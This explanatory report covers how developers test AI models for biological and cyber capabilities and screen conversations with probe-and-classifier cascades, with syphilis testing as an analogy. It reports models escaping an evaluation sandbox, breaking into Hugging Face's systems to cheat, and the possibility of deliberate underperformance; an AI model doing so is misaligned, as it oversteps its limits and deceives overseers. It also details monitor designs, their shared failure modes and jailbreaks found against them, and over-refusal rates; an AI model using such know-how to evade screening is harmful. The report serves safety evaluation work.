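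Suppose that before the trial, an evaluator thought AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or have no effect. The trial would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A negative result should therefore lower the evaluator's probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the two possibilities were instead a tripling and no effect, the probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to 22%.

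The trial was small, but it is still good evidence against a fivefold increase in success by people like these using those models for eight weeks, because the interval for the core tasks extends only to 2.62.

The models' mistakes were part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA assembly task using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The notebooks showed that only 29 participants had used the right DNA pieces with the right method in their last attempt, so only they could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis had recorded 56 participants as having requested the right pieces, which put the success rate at 21% and suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces.

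Choosing the pieces needs no manual skill, so a capable model should have helped with this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, but that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Repeating the trial with current models might therefore show more uplift.

The participants' skill with AI may have mattered too. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more were better at growing cells. But most people managed that task anyway, so this does not show whether better questions would have helped with DNA assembly. In the written study, models often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that many people were not getting the best help the models could give.

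The evidence suggests that the 2025 models had real gaps, which unskilled questioning made worse, and that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It cannot show that a model released in late 2026 would be just as unhelpful.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be very expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. These predictions could help developers decide what to test, but they can't confirm a flag because they are based on the same kind of scores that led to the flag.

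### Attacks on simulated networks

Evaluators can test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by using a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to find weaknesses, move between machines and reach a target. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its main range imitated a small online retailer. No model solved it in 30 attempts without help or in 30 attempts with hints, but the models could solve it when OpenAI supplied part of the solution code.

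The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built much harder ranges. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's end-to-end attack simulations.

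AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken in. The run counts, times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
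| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply with 95% confidence that the true success rate on this network, under the same conditions, is at least 78%.

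Those conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't measure how often the public version would help. The network also had no active defenders, whereas someone at a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended, so the runs do not show how often they would have succeeded on the network as designed. If Sol had the same extra access, the error cannot explain why the newer models succeeded where Sol failed.

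AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyber. The result is strong evidence that they can carry out a long attack without human direction, but it does not cover the whole threshold, which in one version requires attacks on many well-defended real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, covers some of what was missing by using real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any of the Elite ones.

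A range probably shares fewer errors with the first stage than another set of hacking puzzles would. A model can pass a puzzle by remembering a published solution, which won't work on a newly built network. On a range, the model also has to connect many steps and recover when one fails. But ranges and puzzles may both overstate what a model could do against real defenders, because neither usually includes people trying to stop it.

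The clearest evidence can come from an unintended attack. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident showed that the models could attack at least one real system, and that a confirmatory test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

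### What a failed attempt can show

One success proves that a model can do a task under the test conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may be incapable, the evaluators may have prompted it poorly, or the model may succeed only on some attempts.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML) treats absence as a claim that needs its own statistical test. Evaluators first choose a success rate that would be dangerous. They then run independent trials and calculate the probability of seeing so few successes if the model's true rate were that high. They can conclude that the true rate is lower only if this probability is very low, usually below 5%.

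When every trial fails, the calculation is the one behind the rule of three:

| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no successes |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

If Sol had failed all of 12 attempts on Zero Energy, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. To rule out a 1% rate, AISI would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. A single success would raise the total to about 473 runs.

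The success rate that testing should rule out depends on how many times an attacker can try. Even with a 1% success rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe how evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the accumulated evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this can reduce the average number of trials by up to 40%. They also reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

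Testing several capabilities requires a stricter standard for each one. An evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of ten capabilities can allow 0.5% for each. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 consecutive failures per capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the capability is present, so this correction makes a model harder to clear. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections in uplift trials, which start by assuming no uplift, so a strict correction there makes danger harder to detect. The two positions are consistent because both guard against missing a real danger.

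For uplift trials, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. Researchers set a limit on acceptable uplift beforehand, then check whether the whole plausible range of uplift falls within it. The laboratory trial would pass with a fivefold limit but not with a twofold limit.

If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 45 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase in the success rate. Detecting a doubling with the same reliability would take about 440 per group, nearly six times as many as each group in Active Site's trial had.

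Running more trials doesn't fix a flawed test. Repeated runs on one network don't show how the model would perform on company networks in general, and even many failures aren't reassuring if the model is deliberately underperforming in every run. A negative result also applies only to the model tested. Sol's failures on Zero Energy didn't predict the performance of its successor, which solved it in every run it finished.

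### Applying safeguards before confirmation

When a developer can neither confirm a capability nor rule it out, it can apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule that out. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift Anthropic measured in its trials on acquiring bioweapons contributed to the decision.

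OpenAI followed in July, treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it, even if none looked important alone.

By June 2026, OpenAI was using firmer language. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research, states that the model's test results met the High threshold. Models had improved a great deal by then, but the six biology tests the card lists were all written or computer-based, and none measured what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

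In cyber, OpenAI took precautions with Astra only a few weeks before further tests confirmed the Critical rating, and AISI's result later supported it. In biology, developers have more often taken precautions instead of confirming the capability.

The main argument for acting early is that a missed case could be far worse than a false alarm. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times as harmful as putting needless safeguards on a safe one, a developer should act whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. The harm from a missed case could be large. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. These forecasters had overestimated the first trial's effect, so the exact figure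 deserves little weight.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to wait for. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a new model before the trial ended.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, and five completed all the core tasks. But some novices can therefore get that far without AI, so the result is not evidence that a model adds much.

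Opponents of early action can cite the laboratory trial, which included Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive these safeguards as a precaution. The group that could use Opus 4 did no better on the core tasks. This shows that a large rise in written scores can come with little measurable help to novices. The safeguards may still have been necessary, since the trial could have missed a moderate effect and did not test Opus 4 separately.

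Safeguards also hinder people with good reasons to ask about biology. OpenAI reduced this problem for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and offering it only to approved organisations. Researchers elsewhere still have to use models with tighter limits.

Applying safeguards as a precaution can also remove the reason to run a confirmatory test. Once the safeguards are in place, a positive result would change nothing, and a negative one would be hard to trust and soon out of date. The rating then rests on the written benchmark alone, and nobody learns how often the benchmark's flags are wrong. A developer can avoid this by applying safeguards immediately, labelling the rating provisional, and committing to a date for a test that does not rely on written answers.

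## Screening a model's conversations with a cheap classifier and then a stronger one

When a developer rates a model as highly capable in biology or cyberattack, one safeguard it applies is screening the model's conversations. Although a developer tests only a few models a year, people send those models an enormous number of messages. The developer can therefore measure very precisely how often the screen raises a flag, but finding out how often the flags are right is much harder.

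Anthropic has published detailed figures for one such screen, Constitutional Classifiers++. It checks exchanges (a user's message and the model's reply) for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, then trains the classifiers on them.

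### How Anthropic's screen works

The final version of the system has four steps:

1. While Claude writes a reply, a small calculation called a linear probe reads the model's internal activity and keeps a running score of how harmful the exchange looks. The probe runs on all traffic.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange.
3. A separate classifier reads the text of the escalated exchange and gives it a second score. This classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, trained for the task.
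4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

For each token of text, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and training sets the weights (the w's) and the constant b. The total, z, is a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. It converts to a probability like this:

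probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 2 means 88%, and a logit of −4 means about 2%.

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

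One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so during training the probe averages its logits over the latest 16 tokens:

smoothed z = (z for this token + z for each of the 15 before it) ÷ 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. On its own, the 8 would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which means a probability of about 4%. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so it has to store only one number.

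Smoothing matters because the screen checks a reply repeatedly as the model writes it, and a single flag stops the reply. A long, harmless reply gives the probe hundreds of chances to raise a false flag. Training therefore also penalises the probe heavily for rating harm as highly likely at any point in a harmless exchange.

For an escalated exchange, the system calculates:

final z = 0.55 × probe's z + 0.45 × classifier's z

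In syphilis testing, a nonreactive treponemal test can override a reactive first test. In this system, the probe's score still counts for slightly more than half of the final score, so a probe error that causes a needless escalation also raises the final score. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 4 (98%) and the classifier gives it −4 (2%), the combined logit is 0.4, a 60% probability of harm. Whether the system would block that exchange depends on where Anthropic sets the final threshold.

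Anthropic combines the scores of a probe and a classifier because together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone, in a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Equal weights worked nearly as well as the best weights. The researchers chose the best weights using the same exchanges they tested them on, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

### What the four versions cost and how well they resisted attack

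Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with three others. Costs are relative to that of the previous generation of classifiers, which Anthropic set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Live queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
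| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The first stage of a two-stage screen can use most of the compute, because it reads every exchange. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, which reads only about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit for each exchange it reads, the two stages average about 0.33 and 0.10 units per exchange screened, so the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total. The final system uses a probe as its first stage, which takes almost no compute, and escalates only 5.5% of traffic. Its total is about 0.055 units per exchange, roughly an eighth of the third system's 0.43. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute used to run Claude Opus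 4.

The final system refused 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the 0.38% its original classifiers refused in an earlier study. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop is just under a third. The two systems in the middle rows refused a smaller share of queries than the final system did.

Anthropic tested security by offering bounties of up to $35,000 for attacks. It counted a vulnerability as serious if one method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, but no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

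That result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the final system is the strongest. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the previous generation, a difference this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the third system, the difference between those two would occur by chance about half the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

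These attacks test something close to the screen's sensitivity against determined people, but they don't show how often a flag on an ordinary user is correct.

### What the flag rate leaves unknown

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tried the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, meaning the system ran alongside the live product and recorded what it would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and 0.05% of all traffic was still flagged at the end, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges stayed flagged.

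Anthropic's public summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones the system caught. The 0.05% is therefore only an upper limit on the false positive rate. If all 500 flags were false, the specificity would be about 99.95% and the positive predictive value (PPV) would be zero. If 100 were false, the specificity would be about 99.99% and the PPV would be 80%. The published figures don't include a PPV and are consistent with both cases.

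A low flag rate is also partly a design choice. For the earlier systems, the researchers set thresholds to reach a target flag rate, usually 0.1%, on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A classifier that flagged the wrong conversations could meet the same target.

The base rate limits how many of the 500 flags can be right, even if the screen catches every harmful exchange:

| Harmful exchanges | Number per million | Highest possible PPV |
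| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 250 | 50% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 100% |

The number of harmful exchanges among the 999,500 unflagged ones is also unknown, and learning it would require an audit of unflagged traffic.

### How common harmful exchanges are

Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate a base rate for the traffic they screened, but OpenAI has published estimates for other kinds of forbidden content. It has a new model write a new last reply to past conversations, then labels those replies automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that, of every 100,000 conversation turns, 8.6 would break its rules on harassment, about 70 its rules on sexual content, and about 20 its rules on mental health.

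If harmful exchanges about weapons were as common as harassment in that forecast, at most 17% of Anthropic's flags could be correct. Such exchanges are probably rarer, which would lower the limit. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures count bad replies by the model before other safeguards act, so they leave out dangerous requests that the model refuses.

The estimates are also fragile. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published four months earlier, estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000. That is more than five times the later figure, but OpenAI changed its method significantly between the two estimates, so the gap does not show that harassment became rarer.

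OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A labeller that wrongly marked one harmless turn in 10,000 would produce about ten false cases per 100,000 turns, which is more than the harassment estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A rate per exchange also doesn't show whether the harmful exchanges come from a few users or many. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to question a model persistently for weeks or months. Ten harmful exchanges in a million could therefore come from a single person. To judge whether an account is dangerous, a developer needs the base rate among users, which could be higher or lower than the rate among exchanges.

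### Whether the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes

The probe uses the activations of the model that is answering and the classifier uses its text, so they rely on different evidence, just as the two syphilis tests detect different antibodies.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that this difference helps. They used each detector to rank exchanges by how suspicious they were. The probe's ranking matched the larger classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. The exchanges were attackers' attempts to get harmful answers, so the weaker match suggests that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, which is good for sensitivity. But PPV depends mainly on whether they raise false alarms about the same harmless exchanges, which the comparison did not test.

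The two detectors may well make the same mistakes, because they learned from related material. The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of the examples used for the classifiers, using scores from another Constitutional Classifier as labels. The original labels worked about as well, but they came from the same constitution and the same process for generating examples. If the constitution defined harmful requests wrongly, or the artificial examples left out ordinary laboratory work, both detectors could learn the error. The probe also flagged harmless science requests more often than the text classifiers did.

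The third system in the table gives a rough check on whether two text classifiers make the same errors. Anthropic set its larger classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when run alone, and the small classifier escalated about 10% of live traffic. If live traffic resembled WildChat, both classifiers would flag about 0.01% of exchanges if their flags were unrelated, and 0.1% if the small classifier escalated everything the larger one would flag. The actual figure was 0.036%, more than three times what unrelated flags would produce. Some of the excess may be harmful exchanges, which both classifiers should catch, and some may come from differences between WildChat and Anthropic's traffic. The rest would be false alarms that the two classifiers share.

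In the final system, the combined score removes most of the probe's false alarms. If nearly all of the 55,000 escalated exchanges were harmless, fewer than 1% of them stayed flagged. But that rate must be much lower when harmful exchanges are rare. If 10 exchanges in a million were harmful and the screen caught all of them, half the final flags would be right only if 10 of the 55,000 false alarms, or one in 5,500, stayed flagged.

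Google DeepMind and other researchers have worked on similar cascades. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by McKenzie and others, whose probe gives a single score to a whole sequence of text. Anthropic's probe updates its score at every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Hua and others on the best way to combine several monitors within a fixed budget. A larger budget lets designers escalate more exchanges and miss fewer cases, but it does not make the monitors' errors independent.

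### Screening for a topic before screening for harm

OpenAI introduced a different kind of two-stage screen with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier first flags content about biology. A reasoning model then checks the flagged content against a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The screen covers users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final replies.

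OpenAI published these results:

| Stage | What it had to detect | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous help, among difficult biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on content that represented live traffic, so roughly three-quarters of what it escalates in practice should be about biology. OpenAI made the monitor's test deliberately hard by including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. Biology experts labelled every example.

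The monitor's PPV of 64.7% therefore can't be applied to its flags on live traffic, because it depends on what share of the test examples were dangerous. If half were, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, and if a tenth were, about 5%. Dangerous examples are far rarer than that in live traffic, but most harmless ones are also much easier to recognise, so we can't tell from the test whether the real PPV is high or low.

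Multiplying the two sensitivities gives about 80%, but that isn't a reliable estimate for the whole screen. The topic classifier's 96% is for biology in general, and it may be too high for dangerous requests because someone hiding one may also hide its subject. The monitor's 83.8% comes from unusually hard examples, so the monitor may catch a larger share of typical ones. The model is also trained to refuse dangerous requests, which adds another safeguard.

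A classifier can be good at detecting a topic even though almost everything it escalates is harmless. Suppose 2% of messages are about biology and one in 100,000 is a request for dangerous help with it. In a million messages, the topic classifier would escalate about 19,200 of the 20,000 messages about biology and about 6,900 others. At most ten of these 26,000 messages would be dangerous, so at least 99.96% would be harmless.

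The monitor would then have to separate ten dangerous messages from thousands of questions about homework, medicine and research. For half its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,600 of the harmless messages it received.

A first stage that detects harm, like Anthropic's probe, can clear many ordinary biology questions by itself. It escalates the ones it classifies as dangerous, so a second classifier trained to make the same judgement is more likely to repeat its mistakes. A topic classifier's outright errors are easier to correct. If it mislabels a recipe as biology, the monitor is not especially likely to flag the recipe as dangerous.

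Topics are also easier to define and label, and the topic classifier doesn't have to change each time the company revises its rules about what is dangerous. But the savings depend on who uses the product. A topic filter for biology would save little on a model such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, whose users are mostly biologists.

OpenAI has used the topic design widely. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors for GPT-5 without testing them again, because the monitors had not changed. It is unclear whether they were equally accurate on GPT-5's replies. By March 2026, OpenAI was also using a topic classifier and a reasoning monitor for cybersecurity.

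For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs several topic classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and escalates a message if any of them flags it. In higher-risk uses, other activation classifiers detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If one does, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.5 may therefore not hold for its newer models.

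To make its safeguards less likely to fail together, OpenAI also trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers, so that their errors will be less alike. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had warned that ChatGPT agent relied so heavily on monitoring of its reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. In its tests, it found three ways past some of the agent's defences but none past all of them. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, all of which OpenAI patched.

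SecureBio tested the safeguards on two of OpenAI's later models, using requests it had sorted in advance into those the model should refuse and those it should answer:

| Model | Refused when it should refuse | Refused when it should answer | How much a refusal multiplies the odds of a harmful request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% | 18 |

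Astra's safeguards missed about half as many harmful requests as Sol's, but they refused almost five times as many harmless ones. A refusal from Astra is therefore weaker evidence that the user asked for something dangerous. If 1 in 10,000 requests were harmful, about 0.7% of Sol's refusals and about 0.2% of Astra's would be correct. These results include both the models' own refusals and the monitors' blocks, and SecureBio's harmless requests may be more likely to cause refusals than ordinary ones. OpenAI may still have made the right choice if missing a dangerous request is bad enough, but it has more reason to be careful about taking further action against users whose requests the system refuses.

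### How the consequences change the PPV a flag needs

A flag can lead to anything from a short delay to a call to the police. The PPV needed rises with the harm that a false alarm does, relative to the harm that acting on a true case prevents. The ratios in this table are only illustrations:

| Consequence | Harm from a false alarm, compared with harm prevented in a true case | PPV needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
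| Blocked reply | One-thousandth | 0.1% |
| Human review | One-hundredth | 1% |
| Banned account | Equal | 50% |
| Report to police | 19 times as great | 95% |

If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of the flags from Anthropic's screen would be correct. A flag could then justify blocking a reply and perhaps having someone read the conversation, but it would be far too weak to justify banning the user.

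Developers can lower the PPV they need by making false alarms less harmful. If the system pauses a reply only until the second check clears it, the user has just a short wait. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. To reduce the inconvenience, it let users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, send a blocked request to a less capable model.

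A block does more damage when a model is working on its own for hours. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could wrongly slow, pause or stop long tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks whether the model is exceeding its instructions. Because a false alarm can waste a night's work, interrupting a long task needs a better justification than blocking a question the user can rephrase.

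Human review can act as a third test. A reviewer's judgement would have to multiply the odds by 49 to raise a PPV of 2% to 50%, and by about 930 to raise it to 95%, which would be hard when the conversation is ambiguous. Reviewers also cannot read everything. At Anthropic's flagging rate, 100 million exchanges would produce 50,000 flags, and reading each for two minutes would take almost 1,700 hours.

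OpenAI therefore starts with accounts that collect enough flags, giving them a deeper automated check and, in some cases, a manual one. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep their conversations, which limits human review. In its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4, OpenAI reserved manual review for services without such agreements. For many of the others, it relied on automatic message blocks, with no person checking whether the classifier was right.

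Counting a user's flags helps less than it might seem to, because false flags can share a cause. Suppose each harmless exchange has a 0.05% chance of causing a false flag. Someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one, so a single flag is a poor reason to ban anyone. If the errors were independent, only about one such user in 5,800 would get five or more. But a virologist may ask similar questions every day, and whatever caused the first false flag is likely to cause more. Five flags on that account could all come from the same mistake, just as a repeated stool test often gave the same false result.

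An account with many flags may face extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of some capabilities, suspension or a ban. OpenAI can also invite the user to apply for its trusted access programme, which gives approved researchers and security workers more freedom. Stricter blocking makes sense for a group of users who make dangerous requests more often, but it also makes later flags harder to interpret, because the same harmless question is more likely to trigger one. If OpenAI gave those flags full weight, an early mistake could make an account look increasingly suspicious even though the user's behaviour had not changed.

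A ban can also affect people who did nothing to trigger the flags. When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, thousands of customers may send messages through a single account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each customer's messages so OpenAI can block one customer without cutting off the whole product.

During the trials of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its banning process on two days of traffic from people hired to attack the system. Reviewers banned every attacker who had been active, which is good evidence that the process can catch persistent attackers. The test could not measure how often reviewers ban innocent people, because everyone in the queue was an attacker.

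For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI reserved police reports for extreme cases. A report can seriously harm an innocent person, and restoring their account would not undo that harm. Two classifier flags on a single message would rarely justify a report. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as an attempt to buy a pathogen, would add more than running another classifier on the same text.

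## Benign look-alikes and how to report a positive that is not confirmed

A virologist's everyday questions can repeatedly trigger a classifier, much as a lupus patient's blood can repeatedly react in the first syphilis test. Both are false positives caused by a feature shared with true cases. A second test clears such benign look-alikes only if it detects a different feature.

### Why other illnesses trigger the first syphilis test

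The main ingredient of the nontreponemal test is cardiolipin, a fat that chemists first extracted from beef heart. The test contains nothing from the syphilis bacterium. Human cells also need cardiolipin in their mitochondria, which supply their energy. During syphilis, the immune system is exposed to cardiolipin both in the bacterium's membranes and in the human cells that the infection damages. Papp and colleagues cite an experiment in which rabbits with a live infection made more antibody to cardiolipin than rabbits injected with inactivated bacteria, which suggests that damaged cells add to the response.

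Other illnesses can therefore produce the same antibodies in people without syphilis. Papp and colleagues list autoimmune disorders, recent vaccination, malaria, leprosy, HIV and injection drug use as causes of these biological false positives, which occur in an estimated 0.2% to 0.8% of people. They prefer the name "lipoidal antigen" test, after the fats it uses, because "nontreponemal" wrongly implies that the bacterium lacks those fats.

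The evidence is weakest for vaccination. Tuddenham and colleagues found no significant effect in the studies they reviewed. One of 263 military recruits developed a false positive after a series of vaccinations, as did 10 of 575 people who received the smallpox vaccine. But their search ended in 2017, and a later paper reported that COVID-19 mRNA vaccines may cause false reactions in the RPR.

HIV has a clearer effect, although its size varies a lot between studies:

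| People tested | False positives with HIV | False positives without HIV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases | 4% | 0.8% |
| Vienna hospital patients | 2.1% | 0.24% |
| Women in a long-term HIV study | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| People who inject drugs, and gay men | 10.7% | 4.2% |

Papp and colleagues summarise such results as a rate 2.5 to 34.5 times higher in people with HIV. Both ends of that range depend on the comparison group. The highest ratio comes from the study of women, in which 0.2% of the 633 women without HIV, probably one person, had such a result. The lowest comes from a group in which most people injected drugs. That may itself cause false positives, which would explain why the rate was high even among those without HIV. The studies either took place before modern HIV treatment was widely available or did not record how well treatment was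 controlling the virus, so the rate among people whose treatment works well is unknown.

Many false positives are temporary. In a small study that Tuddenham and colleagues reviewed, 25 of 30 people stopped testing positive within about ten weeks. Among 229 drug users with a false positive, only 47 had another at their next visit, typically 18 months later. Other false positives last for years, and these are more likely to be a sign of chronic illness.

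### What a false positive can reveal about a patient

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-depth evaluation of false-positive biological reactions in the syphilis serological diagnosis*, studied such illnesses at West China Hospital in Chengdu. They first searched ten years of results and found 87 patients with biological false positives. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they ran both kinds of test on leftover serum from 1,084 patients, chosen because they had an autoimmune disease, cancer or certain antibodies. They excluded 16 people with a positive treponemal test, which left 1,068.

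| Group | Patients | Biological false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 162 | 75.9% |
| Connective tissue disease | 189 | 62.4% |
| Sjögren's syndrome | 149 | 52.3% |
| Lupus | 297 | 33.0% |
| Cancer | 97 | 36.1% |
| Lupus anticoagulant (an antibody that affects clotting tests) | 82 | 8.5% |
| Antibodies to Epstein-Barr virus | 92 | 2.2% |

These rates are surprisingly high. In an older study that Tuddenham and colleagues reviewed, the RPR gave false positives in seven of 74 people with connective tissue diseases, or about 9%. Part of the difference may come from very weak reactions. Of the 417 false positives in the autoimmune groups, 351 had a titre of 1:1, meaning that only undiluted serum reacted, and technicians read the test by eye. Li and colleagues had no healthy comparison group, so we cannot tell from their results how often ordinary serum would have reacted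 as faintly in their laboratory. All the patients also came from one hospital, and some of the groups were small.

Autoimmune disease often causes a false positive on a syphilis test, but most people who take the test do not have an autoimmune disease. Concluding from the table that a false positive usually means autoimmune disease would therefore be a base-rate mistake. Of the 87 patients from the ten-year search, only six had an autoimmune disease, while 11 had cancer and 30 had no recorded diagnosis.

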